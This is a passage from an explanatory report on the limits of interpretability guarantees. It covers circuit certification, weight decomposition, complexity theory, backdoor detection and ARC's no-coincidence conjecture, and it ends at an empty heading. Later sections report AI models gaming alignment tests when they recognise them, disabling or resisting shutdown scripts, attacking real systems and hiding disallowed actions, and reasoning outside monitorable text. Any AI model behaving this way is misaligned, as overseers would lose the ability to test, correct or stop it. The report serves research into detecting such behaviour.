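An edit adds, deletes or replaces one example. For images, Anani and colleagues mostly use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1. So they can be 99.9% confident that changing any one image would not affect the certified parts. With larger sets of examples, they reach an r of up to 59.

The method treats the circuit search as a black box and takes about 2.4 times as long as a single search, so it works on much larger networks than a verifier can check. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit keeps 13% of the edges, compared with 30% for the ordinary one, and both get every answer right. In ResNet-101, an image-recognition network, certified circuits keep about a third of the units and reach 95% accuracy, while ordinary ones keep 70% and reach 83%.

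The whole network classifies only 78% of the same images correctly. On especially difficult photographs, the network gets 7% right and the certified circuits get 94%. Anani and colleagues take this as a sign that certified circuits capture the concept better. But they test the crocodile circuit only on pictures of crocodiles, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. Also, a circuit that correctly classifies images the network gets wrong does not describe what the network does.

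An inspector may need to see the parts that the method drops. For the class "digital watch", many of the dropped parts respond to hands and wrists, which Anani and colleagues call spurious cues. If the network recognizes watches partly by the wrists they are on, an explanation that leaves out the wrists is less complete.

The certificate also doesn't correct for edges that the search consistently misses. For language models, Anani and colleagues use the gradient method of Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, which can miss two edges when each can substitute for the other. If it misses both in nearly every run, they become "certified out". Anani and colleagues warn that people could mistake a certified circuit for a complete account, although it captures only a subset of the computation.

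### Splitting up the weights

With parameter decomposition, nobody has to decide which parts of the network belong in the explanation. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a study led by the interpretability company Goodfire, write each weight matrix W as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term except the last is a component, which is a column of numbers times a row, like the pieces that simplified the attention table in the Max-of-K networks. Here the components can outnumber the rows and columns of the matrix, and a training process chooses them by their effect on the network's output. The last term, Δ, is the difference between the matrix and the sum of the components, so the full sum is exact by definition.

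Training aims to make only a few components matter for any one input. A second network assigns each component an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. If g measures importance well, multiplying each component by any number between its g and 1 should leave the output almost unchanged. A component with g = 0 can then be on, off or anywhere in between, regardless of how the other unimportant components are set.

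This is a stricter test than switching off all the unimportant components together. Two components that cancel each other out would pass the weaker test, but switching off only one would change the output. There are too many combinations to try them all, so Bushnaq and colleagues draw some at random and use an optimizer to look for especially damaging ones.

The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, decomposing only the 28 million or so outside the embeddings. The decomposition uses about 10,000 components, and on average 205 of them matter at any one token. Many have an obvious role, such as one that is active on "and", "or" and "but". The researchers also used their understanding of the components to edit how the model predicts emoticons. Increasing the number of available components eightfold barely changed how many the decomposition used,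 which suggests that the components reflect structure in the network.

The table shows how well the model predicts text when only some components are running, with Δ always left out. Lower loss means better predictions. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| What is running | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
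| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| All components, with the unimportant ones turned down at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only components with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only components with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

If Δ were restored, the first two rows would be identical. But the explanation of any one prediction includes only the 205 or so components that matter for it, and these alone perform no better than the original model did after 12% of its training, so the components treated as unimportant together contribute a good deal.

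The decomposition does worse when Bushnaq and colleagues search for damaging combinations. They measure the damage as KL divergence, which is how far the altered model's predictions are from the original ones. It is 0.8 after 20 steps of optimization, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320, compared with 67 when all the decomposed matrices are set to zero. A pessimal ablation in a compact proof puts an upper limit on the damage, whereas this search shows only that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst one found. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition is not robust to 160 steps, though they argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable. They describe good reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful decomposition.

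### Decompositions with an error term

Δ is an error term, and an older family of methods also has one. An attribution graph is a diagram of how features influence each other and the output on one prompt. Researchers usually build it with transcoders, the stand-ins for feed-forward blocks described earlier. If t(x) is the transcoder's output and f(x) is the real block's, then

f(x) = t(x) + e(x)

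where e(x) is the error. The graph includes e(x) as a node of its own, without a label or an account of where it comes from. Readers can therefore see how much of the answer depends on something the features don't capture.

Error terms can contain much of what a model has learned. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, which discards the error, typically left a language model no better than one trained with less than a tenth of the computing power. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a published example in which a 16-million-feature autoencoder for one layer of GPT-4 reduced performance to that of a model trained with 10% of the computing power.

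The error term Δ is a fixed set of weights, so anyone can remove it and measure the loss on as much text as they like. The error in an attribution graph is recalculated by subtraction for every input, so a small error on one prompt doesn't guarantee a small error on the next.

### The claim that neurons are already legible

A feed-forward block's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions, so decomposing it into neurons requires no extra training. Each contribution is the neuron's activation times a fixed list of weights. Most researchers gave up on explaining networks this way because so many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, which they attributed to superposition.

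In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), the Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argued that this was a mistake. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights. An automated study that he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

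His explanation is that neurons grow offshoots during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think the neuron detected unrelated things.

Cammarata also went back to InceptionV1, the image-recognition network that had supplied the best-known evidence for superposition. One famous neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, he now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. When he retrained the network with a more modern architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

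Other work partly supports him. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons add two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, conclude that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. Their sparsity test used a model that sends each token to a few specialized blocks, called experts. Keeping only the most active 8% of neurons in the chosen experts raised the loss by just 2.9%.

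*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), objects that this result comes from a single model and leaves out a block that is always on. The critique applies the same limit on loss to 23 models. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 38% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. An account of a single prediction by the largest model would therefore have to cover about 286,000 neurons to stay within the limit.

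*Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that ARC's Jacob Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% probably measure different things, since Cammarata counts neurons whose job someone can describe, while ARC asks whether an explanation accounts for what the network does. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the Goodfire work but notes that nobody knows whether it applies to commercial models with secret architectures.

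Cammarata says his percentages are only a rough guide and depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job. Even at face value, they would leave a large remainder. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so 2–4% of the poles is between 65,000 and 130,000. Still, the evidence makes it likely that neurons are much easier to describe than most researchers believed in 2023, which would give inspectors a better starting point.

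### Why adding up is not enough

Neurons, weight components with Δ, and features with an error term all add up exactly. It is tempting to conclude that an explanation made of such parts leaves nothing out. But exact sums are easy to come by. Take any weight matrix W and a matrix R of random numbers. Then

W = R + (W − R)

is exact, and neither part means anything. The sum is an accounting identity, which holds however someone divides up the network. Evidence that one division is better than another has to come from elsewhere, such as the ablation tests of Bushnaq and colleagues.

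A part can also be included in the sum but have the wrong label. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the model towards the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about a password-cracking program and one about who wrote a Gospel. Its automated description doesn't mention John. Bushnaq and colleagues found components that mainly track a token's position near the start of the text, a role their automated labels had missed. In some decompositions, they also saw signs of single components doing two unrelated jobs.

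Researchers check labels by sampling inputs, which can miss rare behavior. Suppose a neuron labeled "boats" also responds to one particular 40-bit string, which a random sample will almost certainly not include. The decomposition includes the neuron and its full contribution, but the label is wrong about the input an attacker would use.

Even correct labels do not explain what the components do together. In one attention layer of the Goodfire model, 15 components help compute each token's query and 48 help compute its key, forming 720 pairs. The strength of each pair can vary with the attention head and the distance between the two tokens. The layer adds up the pairs' contributions and converts the totals into attention weights that sum to 1, so the effect of each pair depends on all the others. The whole model has about 10,000 components in use, or roughly 50 million possible pairs.

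## The case that no general guarantee exists

Every method described so far becomes harder to apply as networks grow. The methods are new, so some of this difficulty may be temporary. But several results in theoretical computer science suggest that no efficient method can give a completeness guarantee for every possible network. These results leave open whether a guarantee is possible for the particular network an inspector has to judge.

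### Programs that may never stop

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, concerns non-trivial properties of what programs compute, meaning properties that some programs have and others don't. For any such property, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it. One example is the property "never prints a forbidden word".

The proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops. For any program A, one can write a new program that runs A without printing anything and then prints the forbidden word. The new program prints the word if and only if A stops, so an algorithm that could always tell whether a program prints the forbidden word could also decide whether A stops.

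A single run of a fixed neural network always stops after a known number of operations, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. If the network has finitely many possible inputs, someone could in principle try them all, as Gross and colleagues did with their Max-of-K networks. For a language model, that check is still decidable, but it would take more computation than anyone could ever perform.

The theorem becomes relevant again when a language model runs in a loop with no limit on time or external memory. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to go through the even numbers above 2 and print DONE if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. If the agent does exactly that, an inspector must know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true to predict whether the agent will ever print DONE. The theorem is also relevant when an agent has tools that run code, because the agent can write and run any program.

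A time limit removes the problem. For example, whether an agent prints a forbidden word within its first million steps is decidable, because the agent can read and write only a limited amount in that time. Even without a limit, Rice's theorem rules out only an algorithm that is right about every program. It permits an algorithm that sometimes answers "don't know", as well as proofs about individual programs. For instance, one can prove that a program that ignores its input and prints 0 never prints anything else.

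### The cost of checking

Computational hardness is a more serious obstacle, because it affects fixed networks too. A network can imitate logic gates on inputs x and y that are each 0 or 1:

- AND: ReLU(x + y − 1)
- OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)
- NOT: 1 − x

A network built from these gates can compute any logical formula. Deciding whether any input makes the network output 1 then means deciding whether any combination of TRUE and FALSE values makes the formula true. This is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

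P is the class of problems that can be solved quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly once found. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would make every problem in NP quick to solve, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Determining whether an arbitrary network ever produces a stated output is NP-hard, so a quick method for doing this would prove that P = NP. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but the question is still open.

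The hard part is determining whether the network ever outputs 1. Whatever formula the network contains, a few tens of thousands of random inputs are enough to estimate, to within a percentage point, how often it does. This hardness is therefore a much bigger obstacle to claims about very rare outputs than to claims about average performance.

### Searching for circuits

Finding circuits is hard too. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyzes questions that researchers ask about circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks built from layers of neurons without attention. It treats each neuron as a separate part. Transformers contain such networks as their feed-forward blocks.

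In the table, a sufficient circuit is one that gives the same output as the whole network when the rest of the network is set to zero. A coNP problem is one where a "no" answer is quick to check, and a #P problem is one of counting the solutions to an NP problem.

| Question | For one given input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
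| How many such circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Is there a set of at most u neurons whose removal changes the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Is there a set of at most k neurons that overlaps with every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a set H? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Find a sufficient circuit and one neuron that it can't do without | Quick | Unknown |

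Σ₂ᵖ is a class of problems of the form "is there a circuit such that, for every input, …?", and most computer scientists believe it contains problems harder than any in NP. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this gap partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test set often fail on other inputs. Finding a circuit that is faithful on the test set is easier than finding one that is faithful on every input, which is what users care about.

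The question about removing any k neurons is the closest to circuit completeness, because it concerns whether a behavior has backups. It is manageable for a given input when the set of neurons H is small, since an inspector can then test every subset of H. But an inspector who doesn't know where the backups are can't choose a small H that is sure to contain them.

Accepting a slightly larger circuit than necessary doesn't make the search easy either. Adolfi and colleagues prove that no quick algorithm can always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons, or a fixed percentage, of the smallest sufficient one. They also rule out several kinds of algorithm that may occasionally fail. These results assume P ≠ NP or similar standard conjectures.

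The question in the last row is quick to answer because only one neuron in the circuit has to be indispensable. Removing neurons one by one until the output changes, then putting the last one back, leaves a circuit that reproduces the output and needs that neuron to do so. Any number of the other neurons may be doing nothing. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a popular automated method, which removes one part at a time if the effect is small, is well suited to this easier question. That would explain why it finds interesting circuits that are neither minimal nor faithful on new inputs.

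They also prove that several of the problems stay hard when networks have few layers. This result assumes FPT ≠ W[1], which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. One of the main reasons to believe it was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that any algorithm for a standard form of satisfiability needs exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI refuted that hypothesis in late October 2026, as Aaronson (2026) mentions in *Podcast about the Topic*. The refutation removes an important argument for FPT ≠ W[1], but it doesn't show that FPT = W[1]. The NP-hardness results are unaffected because they don't depend on the hypothesis.

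### Why trained networks may be easier

These are all worst-case results. A problem counts as hard if every quick method fails on some network, even if nobody would ever train that network. Trained networks can be much easier to analyze. For the Max-of-K networks, the cubic proof was quick even where brute force was infeasible.

Satisfiability is NP-complete, but existing solvers handle many large practical cases. Adolfi and colleagues therefore suggest translating the NP-complete questions in the table into satisfiability problems. This works for questions about given inputs, but they expect no such shortcut for sufficient circuits that must hold on all inputs.

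They accept that trained networks might have an internal structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far is against it, mostly because current search methods give inconsistent or unfaithful circuits. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a poor search method would also fail on an easy problem. How hard trained networks are to inspect is an empirical question that the worst-case theorems don't settle.

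### Rival explanations that pass the same tests

A network can contain many circuits that are each sufficient for a behavior, so the behavior may have no unique circuit. In an XOR example from Hadad and colleagues, two circuits with no parts in common each computed the network's output. Researchers who agree on a circuit's parts can also disagree about what it does.

Take a network that outputs 1 if two bits, a and b, are different. One hidden neuron computes ReLU(a − b), the other computes ReLU(b − a), and the output is their sum. One researcher might say that the network combines its two neurons with an OR gate, and another might say that it uses XOR. The two gates give different results only if both neurons are 1. That never happens, because a can't be both larger and smaller than b. So both explanations predict the output correctly for every possible input.

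An intervention can distinguish between the OR and XOR descriptions. Setting the first neuron to its value on the input (1, 0) and the second to its value on (0, 1) makes both 1. The output is then 2, whereas OR would give 1 and XOR would give 0, which suggests that addition is a better description than either. But the network never enters this state on its own, so someone has to decide whether its behavior there matters.

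Running more interventions doesn't always reveal how a network works. Even in tiny networks, several different algorithms can get a perfect score on the same intervention test, and a single algorithm can match several different parts of the network equally well. Interventions can also seem to support a false explanation, as Wu and colleagues found with the coset account of group operations.

How much this matters depends on what "complete" means. A performance claim is unaffected, since any valid proof will do. Circuit completeness still makes sense if the list includes the parts of every circuit the network uses, not just those of the first one found. But a complete explanation can no longer mean the only correct account of the network's algorithm. One response is to require only that an explanation predict what the network does and help people change it. A stricter response is to require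 that it pass several kinds of test. Both are sensible ways to choose between explanations, but neither limits how much an explanation can leave out.

### Mechanisms that efficient inspection cannot detect

Under certain cryptographic assumptions, a network can contain a mechanism that no efficient inspection can detect, even if the inspector can read every weight. If those assumptions hold, no efficient method can establish the no-harm claim for arbitrary networks from their weights alone.

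The assumptions include the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, since a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't rule them out, because an algorithm can run faster than exponential time and still be far too slow to reverse such a function. The Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI proved in the same month, concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions, and its proof doesn't show whether one-way functions exist either.

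The Alignment Research Center replies in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* that an inspector can judge a network together with the inputs it receives. Someone who can't tell whether a network has a hidden trigger may still recognize the trigger when it arrives as an input.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, study backdoor detection as a game. An attacker chooses an input distribution and a function f that outputs 0 or 1. An input drawn at random from the distribution becomes the trigger. The attacker then chooses f*, which must differ from f on the trigger but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which. The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose it could make the two cases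 indistinguishable.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best achievable chance of winning is

1 − Θ(d × ε)

(or one half, if that is higher). The symbol Θ means "up to a constant factor", and d is the VC dimension of the set of functions the attacker can choose from, which is the largest number of inputs that those functions can label in every possible combination. For neural networks, d is similar to the number of weights.

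The defender wins by training several new models, each on a small sample of the suspect function's outputs, and taking their vote on the suspicious input. When ε is small, the samples rarely include an input on which f* differs from f, so the new models learn to behave like f. If their vote differs from the suspect function's output, the input is probably the trigger.

If d is a billion for the network that fails on one 40-bit string, then d × ε is about 0.0009, and the constants in the proof by Christiano and colleagues give the defender at least a 98% chance of winning. But the version of this strategy in the proof takes exponential time.

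An efficient defense exists for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently. But for general logic circuits, which can express about as much as neural networks can, the cryptographic assumptions imply that an efficient defender can do barely better than guessing.

Decision trees are an encouraging intermediate case. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. The defense follows the input to its leaf and raises an alarm if the leaf is unusually deep.

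Suppose f and f* are trees with at most 1,000 leaves each, and they differ only on a single 40-bit string, the trigger. Any other string that reached the same two leaves as the trigger would get the same two answers, so the trees would differ on that string too. The checks on the way to the two leaves must therefore cover all 40 bits, so at least one of the leaves must be 20 or more steps deep. A random string reaches such a deep leaf of f with probability at most 1,000/2^20, or about 0.1%. The deep leaf is therefore almost certainly in f*, and an alarm at depth 20 catches the trigger with few false alarms.

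This defense detects the trigger from how the tree reaches its answer, without any sampling. ARC would like to do the same with neural networks. Christiano and colleagues say they have no other examples of such defenses.

The paper also acknowledges the limits of the game. Its main concern is a model that learns in training to behave well only while it thinks it is in training. Such a model's trigger would depend on its own reasoning and would not be random, and new models trained to replace it might develop the same fault. On the other hand, the impossibility result applies to an inspector who has only the finished network. A developer can observe the whole training process, which may reveal faults hidden in the finished weights.

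### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

ARC needs remarkable behavior to have a reason that someone can write down, but it doesn't need a method that works on every network an attacker could build. It has turned the idea that such reasons exist into a mathematical conjecture about reversible circuits, which are logic circuits whose inputs can always be recovered from their outputs.

Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives C and a string of advice π, such that

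- if P(C) is true, then V(C, π) = 1 for some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

V acts as a verifier, and π is the explanation that someone offers it.

P would be an extraordinary coincidence in a random circuit. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and each has about a 2^(−n) chance of producing an output that does too. If the outputs are independent, the chance that none of them do is

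(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n)

For n = 10, this means about a million inputs, around a thousand expected matches, and a probability of about 10^−445 of no matches. Yet some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. A circuit that flips every bit, for example, turns any input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has it for some reason that fits into a short π.

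ARC chose P so that sampling wouldn't be enough. In an earlier version, the property was that a circuit always outputs 1, and a verifier could have done well by trying a few inputs and ignoring π. With P, finding a counterexample in a random circuit takes about 2^n tries.

The case for the conjecture rests on a principle proposed by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. This is an intuition drawn from experience with mathematics, and ARC reports that some researchers it consulted don't share it. Deciding whether P(C) holds is coNP-hard, so a verifier that never made mistakes would imply NP = coNP, which most theorists reject. ARC stresses that the conjecture is much weaker than NP = coNP because it allows mistakes on 1% of random circuits.

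That allowance also limits how far the conjecture could support a completeness guarantee. ARC considers a circuit that leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. For each setting of the first n bits, there are 2^n relevant inputs, each with a 2^(−n) chance of a match. Since the scrambling is the same for every setting, P holds with probability 1/e, or about 37%. V must accept every such circuit with property P, and ARC expects it to accept the others too, because nothing visible distinguishes them. An accepted explanation would therefore make P plausible but not guarantee it.

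The conjecture also covers only the existence of a suitable π. ARC is making a separate bet that someone can find it quickly.

### Whether anyone can settle it

The conjecture is still open. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* notes that if it is false, then NP ≠ coNP and therefore P ≠ NP, so refuting it would settle one of the hardest problems in the field. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out a circuit that satisfies P by chance. ARC still hopes to find a specific verifier that probably works.

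*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* leans toward the view that the conjecture is false. It shows that, under an additional assumption, the conjecture implies versions of itself with arbitrarily small error rates, although the verifier may need exponentially more time as the error rate shrinks. This result makes the conjecture a stronger claim than it seems, but is only a weak argument against it. Hilton finds the stronger version plausible and doesn't see why the additional assumption should hold.

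Hilton says ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if P turned out not to be rare among random circuits. That now looks very unlikely, given a 2025 proof that the outputs of random reversible circuits are nearly independent (cited in Dunbar and Aaronson, *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, 2025).

Dunbar and Aaronson set out to move the conjecture from circuits to neural networks. They first needed random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, and they found a simple condition for this. Let σ be the activation function, the nonlinear step that each neuron applies (ReLU is one example). In very wide and deep networks with suitably scaled random weights, the outputs become nearly independent exactly when σ is nonlinear and

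E[σ(z)] = 0, with z drawn from a standard normal distribution

To see why, follow the correlation k between the network's activations on two different inputs. Each layer changes k to

(a₀² + a₁²k + 2a₂²k² + 6a₃²k³ + …) / E[σ(z)²]

where the numbers a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on describe the shape of σ, and a₀ is its average, E[σ(z)]. If a₀ is zero, k shrinks towards zero from layer to layer. ReLU has a positive average, so two inputs that start with a correlation of 0 have one of about 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and eventually the network treats them almost alike. The function tanh, an S-shaped curve centered on zero, meets the condition. So does ReLU after subtracting 1/√(2π).

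Dunbar and Aaronson then state a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs, layers of width n, and depth proportional to log n. The rare property is that none of the 2^n inputs of +1s and −1s makes all n outputs negative. The verifier and the advice string work as before.

This wording seems to need fixing. Each of the 2^n inputs has a 2^(−n) chance of an all-negative output, so a random network has one such input on average. If the outputs are independent, about 37% of random networks have none and therefore satisfy the property. All of these would need an acceptable π, but the conjecture allows at most 1% of random networks to have one. Requiring only half of the n outputs to be negative would fix this, because a random network would then have about 2^(n/2) such inputs and would be extremely unlikely to have none.

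Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their no-coincidence conjecture is true. They would regard its truth as evidence that rare behavior leaves detectable structure, and its falsity as a reason to expect inscrutable circuits inside AI models. They also acknowledge that reversible circuits still have one advantage over neural networks, because the dependence between a reversible circuit's outputs is exponentially small and a neural network might need exponentially wide layers to match this.

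## The case for inspecting without a completeness guarantee

People who have to inspect a model before its release can't wait for someone to settle these conjectures. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic both used to aim for a full understanding of neural networks, but now put more weight on what they find in an inspection than on how much of the network they can explain.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits the researcher Chris Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to open the black box and "understand all its pieces". In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), as quoted by testingthewaters, Elhage and colleagues compare the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped this might even help them anticipate safety problems in models not yet built.

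### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the DeepMind team had dropped complete reverse engineering as its goal. They concede that this is technically giving up, but their aim is for artificial general intelligence to go well, and they think that doesn't require near-complete reverse engineering.

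Much of the evidence that persuaded the team came from sparse autoencoders, which they studied for much of 2024. They had hoped sparse autoencoders would turn any activation into a readable list of features. They measured progress by how well a model performed when it ran on the reconstructed activations, for a given number of active features. Better designs raised this score, but the team could not say how much the improvement mattered. Zero error would have been ideal but seemed unrealistic, and nobody knew how small the error had to be for any particular purpose.

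The team learned more from practical tests. They had predicted that a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, would handle unfamiliar inputs better if it used a few autoencoder features. This was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at making a model forget things. They were good at finding things nobody was looking for, such as features that track whether the model knows any facts about a given person or place. The team decided that autoencoders were useful, but not useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

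A larger autoencoder captures concepts that were part of a smaller one's error. So at least some of that error is meaningful, and an inspector can't dismiss it as noise.

Nanda and colleagues list other obstacles. When researchers ablate part of a network, other parts compensate, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do, which makes the results of experiments harder to interpret. Features can be spread over several layers. Modern models also write long chains of reasoning, use tools and respond to the results, so an explanation would have to cover more.

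They think a network has some legible structure that drives its behavior in broad terms, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. Past successes came from the legible part. The team is content with strategies that "ignore/bound the messy heuristics", even if understanding stays incomplete. Of those two options, only bounding the heuristics would provide a completeness guarantee.

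Neel Nanda, who leads the team, was blunter in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. He sees no realistic prospect of understanding enough of a model's messiness to give the robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability. In Wiblin's summary, the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". But Cammarata, who finds most neurons readable, thinks the outlook is far better than the field had feared. Nanda and his colleagues don't rule out that reverse engineering will eventually work, though they want it to be one bet among several.

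### Judging an inspection by a task

The team now measures its work with proxy tasks, which are objective tests on current models that track progress towards something researchers want to do with future models. The simplest kind is a prediction, for instance that a certain change to the prompt will stop a model from deceiving its user. Nanda and colleagues want researchers to try the methods that take the least effort first, and to judge reverse engineering by the same tasks rather than by its approximation error.

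Their main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned behavior had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a steering vector for "this is a test". A steering vector is a list of numbers that pushes a model's activations towards or away from a concept. When they subtracted this one from the activations, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. Nobody had a detailed account of what was happening inside the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the steering vector.

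In another case, the DeepMind team studied a model's written reasoning and behavior without looking inside it. While working through math problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro received notice that it would be shut down before it could finish, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown did, the model always complied. But the organization Palisade later found that some Codex models, which specialize in coding, occasionally resist shutdown even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation's success on Gemini didn't guarantee that it would hold for other models.

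Nanda and colleagues warn that proxy tasks can mislead. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. They have similar doubts about a test they otherwise admire, in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others tried to find it. The searchers had access to a dataset that included the suspicious training documents, so some succeeded with little more than a clever text search.

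A test on one model with one hidden goal uses a single specimen, whereas NASA's standard method for testing crack detection uses 29. A method that detects only 5% of hidden goals would still pass a single-specimen test 5% of the time, so one success shows, with 95% confidence, only that the detection rate is above 5%.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change on December 3, 2026 (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Its primary focus had been a long-term effort to fully understand how networks work by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the preceding year, the team moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the root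 causes of unwanted behavior.

The team still pursues the long-term aim, but mainly as basic science. It studies how models think and how they generalize from their training, but Lindsey describes this as work at different levels of abstraction, which need not start with a full list of components.

Lindsey's reasons come more from what models now do than from the failure of any method. Claude models have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and its internals are a natural place to look. The team also wants to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

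Another reason to inspect models is that reading their written reasoning may be getting less reliable as a safeguard. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of the tools Anthropic has built for this kind of inspection. The method starts with two copies of the model under inspection. One learns to describe an activation in ordinary language, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activation closely, so the description has to carry information about it.

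Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the tool on the model and found cases in which it believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with independent methods. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than those without it.

That is a good record for finding things, but the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. One critic objects in *The pragmatic interpretability trap* that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the tool can invent thoughts the model never had. The critic also fears that once researchers compete on such benchmarks, work that raises scores will displace work that produces understanding. Nanda and colleagues partly accept the second point. They disagree among themselves about how much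 undirected science the field needs, but want some of it to continue.

### What an incomplete inspection can prove

An inspection can prove that a network has a flaw without explaining the rest of the network. If it finds an input on which the network does something forbidden, anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input, and one confirmed case refutes the claim that the network does no harm. This holds even if the inspector understood little about the network or found the input by an unsound method.

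Evidence from a modified network is a little weaker. The 8% for Sonnet 4.5 came from a model with altered activations. Nanda and colleagues point out that a steering vector might itself contain something that causes misbehavior, though they don't think that happened here. Even if it had, the original score of 0% would still have been weak evidence, because the model had recognized the tests.

The value of a clean result, however, depends on how often the inspection misses flaws, and a method's past discoveries don't show this. Someone who has found ten flaws may have found all of them or ten out of a thousand.

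### Two checks that each miss 20% of flaws

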